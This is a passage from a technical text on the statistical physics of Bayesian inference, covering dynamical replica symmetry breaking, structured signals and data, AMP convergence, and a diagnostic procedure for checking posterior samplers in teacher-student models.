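A matched posterior can split into exponentially many clusters without the overlap histogram showing it. For example, the matrix-tensor model at $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=6$ has two stable solutions. The uninformative solution, $q=0$, has free entropy zero and dominates the other, which has $q=\frac12$ and free entropy $-0.0028$. At $N=10{,}000$, the posterior therefore has a fraction $e^{-28}$ of its mass on vectors near the teacher.

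By the Nishimori identity, the teacher has the same distribution as a student. If the teacher sits in a cluster with a share $e^{-28}$ of the posterior, so does a typical student, and there must be about $e^{28}$, or $10^{12}$, such clusters. Two students in the same cluster have overlap $\frac12$, but two students chosen at random almost never fall in the same cluster, so their overlap is close to zero. The overlap therefore concentrates, the average squared covariance vanishes, the marginals decouple, and AMP computes them correctly.

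Physicists call this phase dynamical replica symmetry breaking. The static kind, where the overlap of two students varies, requires a few clusters to hold most of the weight. According to Zdeborová and Krzakala, matched problems with a first-order transition always have the dynamical kind. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues match the thresholds of inference to those of the same system without a teacher, provided that $q=0$ is always a solution. In that system, clusters appear where inference first has a non-zero solution ($\lambda=0.464$ in this example), a few clusters come to hold most of the weight at the first-order transition ($\lambda=0.542$), and the de Almeida–Thouless instability occurs where $q=0$ becomes unstable ($\lambda=1$).

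The clusters make sampling hard. A Markov chain started at the teacher is in equilibrium from the first step, because the teacher is an exact sample from the posterior. But its overlap with the starting point settles near $\frac12$ and stays there for a time exponential in $N$, whereas the overlap would fall to zero if the chain explored the whole posterior.

Samplers that use message passing can fail for a different reason. Diffusion-based methods build a sample by simulating a direct measurement of all the unknowns whose strength $s$ grows from zero, and they need the posterior mean at every $s$. With $s$ added to $r$ in the equations at $\lambda=0.5$, the informative solution has the larger free entropy from $s\approx0.011$, but the uninformative one remains stable until $s\approx0.034$. Between these values AMP returns the wrong means, even though it was right at $s=0$. A vanishing hint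 does not help here, because no known transformation describes the symmetry between clusters. No remedy is needed to compute the marginals alone.

### Structure in the signal

The argument against static symmetry breaking in matched inference assumes that the unknowns are independent under the prior. *Bayesian Inference with Structured Signal* drops this assumption. The teacher is drawn from an Ising model on the three-link graph, with coupling $\kappa$ between linked labels, and the student is given $\kappa$.

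Mild structure in the labels lowers the $K$ at which inference becomes possible, from $0.881$ for independent labels to $0.818$ at $\kappa=0.4$. For $\kappa$ above $0.549$ the prior already makes most labels agree, and the reports improve the estimated labels only if $K>\kappa$. When $K\le\kappa$, every coupling $\kappa+KJ_{ij}$ in the posterior is non-negative, so all the means have the same sign and the estimate is the one that the prior alone would give.

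For $\kappa$ below $-0.881$, linked labels tend to differ, but loops in the graph prevent them all from doing so, and the prior itself is a glass with static symmetry breaking. With no data, the posterior equals the prior, so it is glassy too. At $\kappa=-1.2$, it remains glassy until $K\approx0.398$. The Nishimori identity still holds in this phase, but it does not make the distribution of either overlap narrow.

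The calculation locates the transition but does not give reliable overlaps beyond it. In simulations at $\kappa=-0.9$ with $10^4$ labels, belief propagation converged less often as $K$ decreased, and at small $K$ it did worse than the prior alone. When it ignored the structure, it always converged but gave even worse estimates. *Statistical Mechanics of Inference in Epidemic Spreading* (2023) reports a similar failure to converge with the correct parameters when an epidemic starts with few people and spreads easily. It conjectures that replica symmetry breaking causes the failure.

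### Structure in the data

Correlated inputs usually change the relation between $q$ and $r$ and leave decoupling intact. For linear regression let $A=\Phi^\top\Phi/(N\Delta)$. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the error $E=1-q$ is the average of $1/(1+a)$ over the eigenvalues $a$ of $A$. In terms of the R-transform, the function of the spectrum that appeared in the TAP equations for correlated noise, this says

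$$r=R_A(-E),\qquad E=\frac1{1+r}.$$

If the eigenvectors of $A$ are uniformly random, the first equation also holds for other priors, and only the second changes. Independent entries give $R_A(-E)=\alpha/(\Delta+E)$, which is the earlier formula. A square design with orthogonal columns gives $R_A=1/\Delta$ for every $E$. At $\alpha=\Delta=1$, the error is $0.618$ with independent entries and $0.5$ with orthogonal columns. The lower value is the error on one weight for a student who knows all the others, because with orthogonal columns the posterior factorises over all $N$ weights.

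*Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise* (Chen, Skerk and colleagues, 2026) treats a rectangular matrix that is the product of two unknown vectors plus noise with dependent entries. The replica-symmetric solution depends on the noise only through the distribution of its singular values. The solution's fixed points coincide with those of a message-passing algorithm designed for such noise. The algorithm should reach the optimal error when there is one fixed point, but its error can be higher when there are several. The free entropy formula is an unproved replica prediction.

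*On Convergence of Approximate Message Passing* (2014) shows that AMP can diverge on inputs with a non-zero mean, even in a fully matched problem. In exact arithmetic, the state evolution would keep the two overlaps equal and converge. But once the mean exceeds a critical value, this equality becomes unstable, and rounding errors are enough to drive the iteration away. The divergence comes from the algorithm, not the posterior, and one can remove its cause by subtracting the mean of each column from the inputs and treating the resulting common offset as one more unknown.

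### A diagnostic procedure

The tests below need simulated data with a known teacher, several independent chains that sample the posterior, and at least three system sizes.

1. Compare the overlap of a student and the teacher with the overlap of two students, as distributions over many datasets. For data simulated from the student's own model, any difference beyond sampling error means that the code is wrong or the chains have not reached the posterior. Real data have no known teacher, but held-out examples can stand in for one. In linear regression the average squared residual on new data should equal the student's own forecast, the assumed noise variance plus $V$.
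2. Plot the overlaps between independent chains for one dataset at a time. A replica-symmetric posterior gives one peak whose width falls like $1/\sqrt N$, so it should be twice as wide at $N=2500$ as at $N=10{,}000$.
3. Estimate the average squared covariance from four independent students, as the average of $Q_{12}^2-2Q_{12}Q_{13}+Q_{12}Q_{34}$, and multiply it by $N$. The result should not depend on $N$. For the $\pm1$ matrix at $\lambda=2$ it is $0.54$ after aligning the signs, while without alignment it grows like $0.38N$.
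4. Compute the standardised fields $(h_i-r\,x_i^*)/\sqrt r$ from a converged AMP run. They should have mean 0, variance 1, and no skewness beyond a standard error of about $\sqrt{6/N}$, or $0.024$ at $N=10{,}000$. The sparse example with revealed neighbours has skewness $-1.36$. AMP also supplies the variances $v_i$, from which one can check that $g<1$.

| Situation | Student–teacher and student–student overlaps | Histogram over students | $N\,\times$ average squared covariance | Fields |
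|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, decoupled | equal | one narrow peak | constant | Gaussian, mean and variance both given by $r$ |
| Sign symmetry | equal | peaks at $\pm q$ | grows like $N$ | Gaussian after alignment |
| First-order transition | equal | two peaks across datasets | unusually large | a different $r$ in each solution |
| Wrong model, $g<1$ | different | one narrow peak | constant | Gaussian, mean and variance disagree |
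| Wrong model, $g>1$ | different | broad at every $N$ | grows like $N$ | AMP does not converge |
| Sparse graph | equal | one narrow peak | constant | skewed, with $P(h)=e^{2h}P(-h)$ |
| Clusters, matched | equal | one narrow peak | constant | Gaussian |

If the chains have sampled it correctly, a clustered posterior gives the same results in the table as an unclustered one. Starting a chain at the teacher and tracking its overlap with the teacher over time reveals the clusters. If this overlap levels off above the overlap between independent students, the chain is stuck in a cluster. The test needs several values of $N$, because the escape time grows exponentially with $N$ and the chain may escape before the plateau is visible in a small system.
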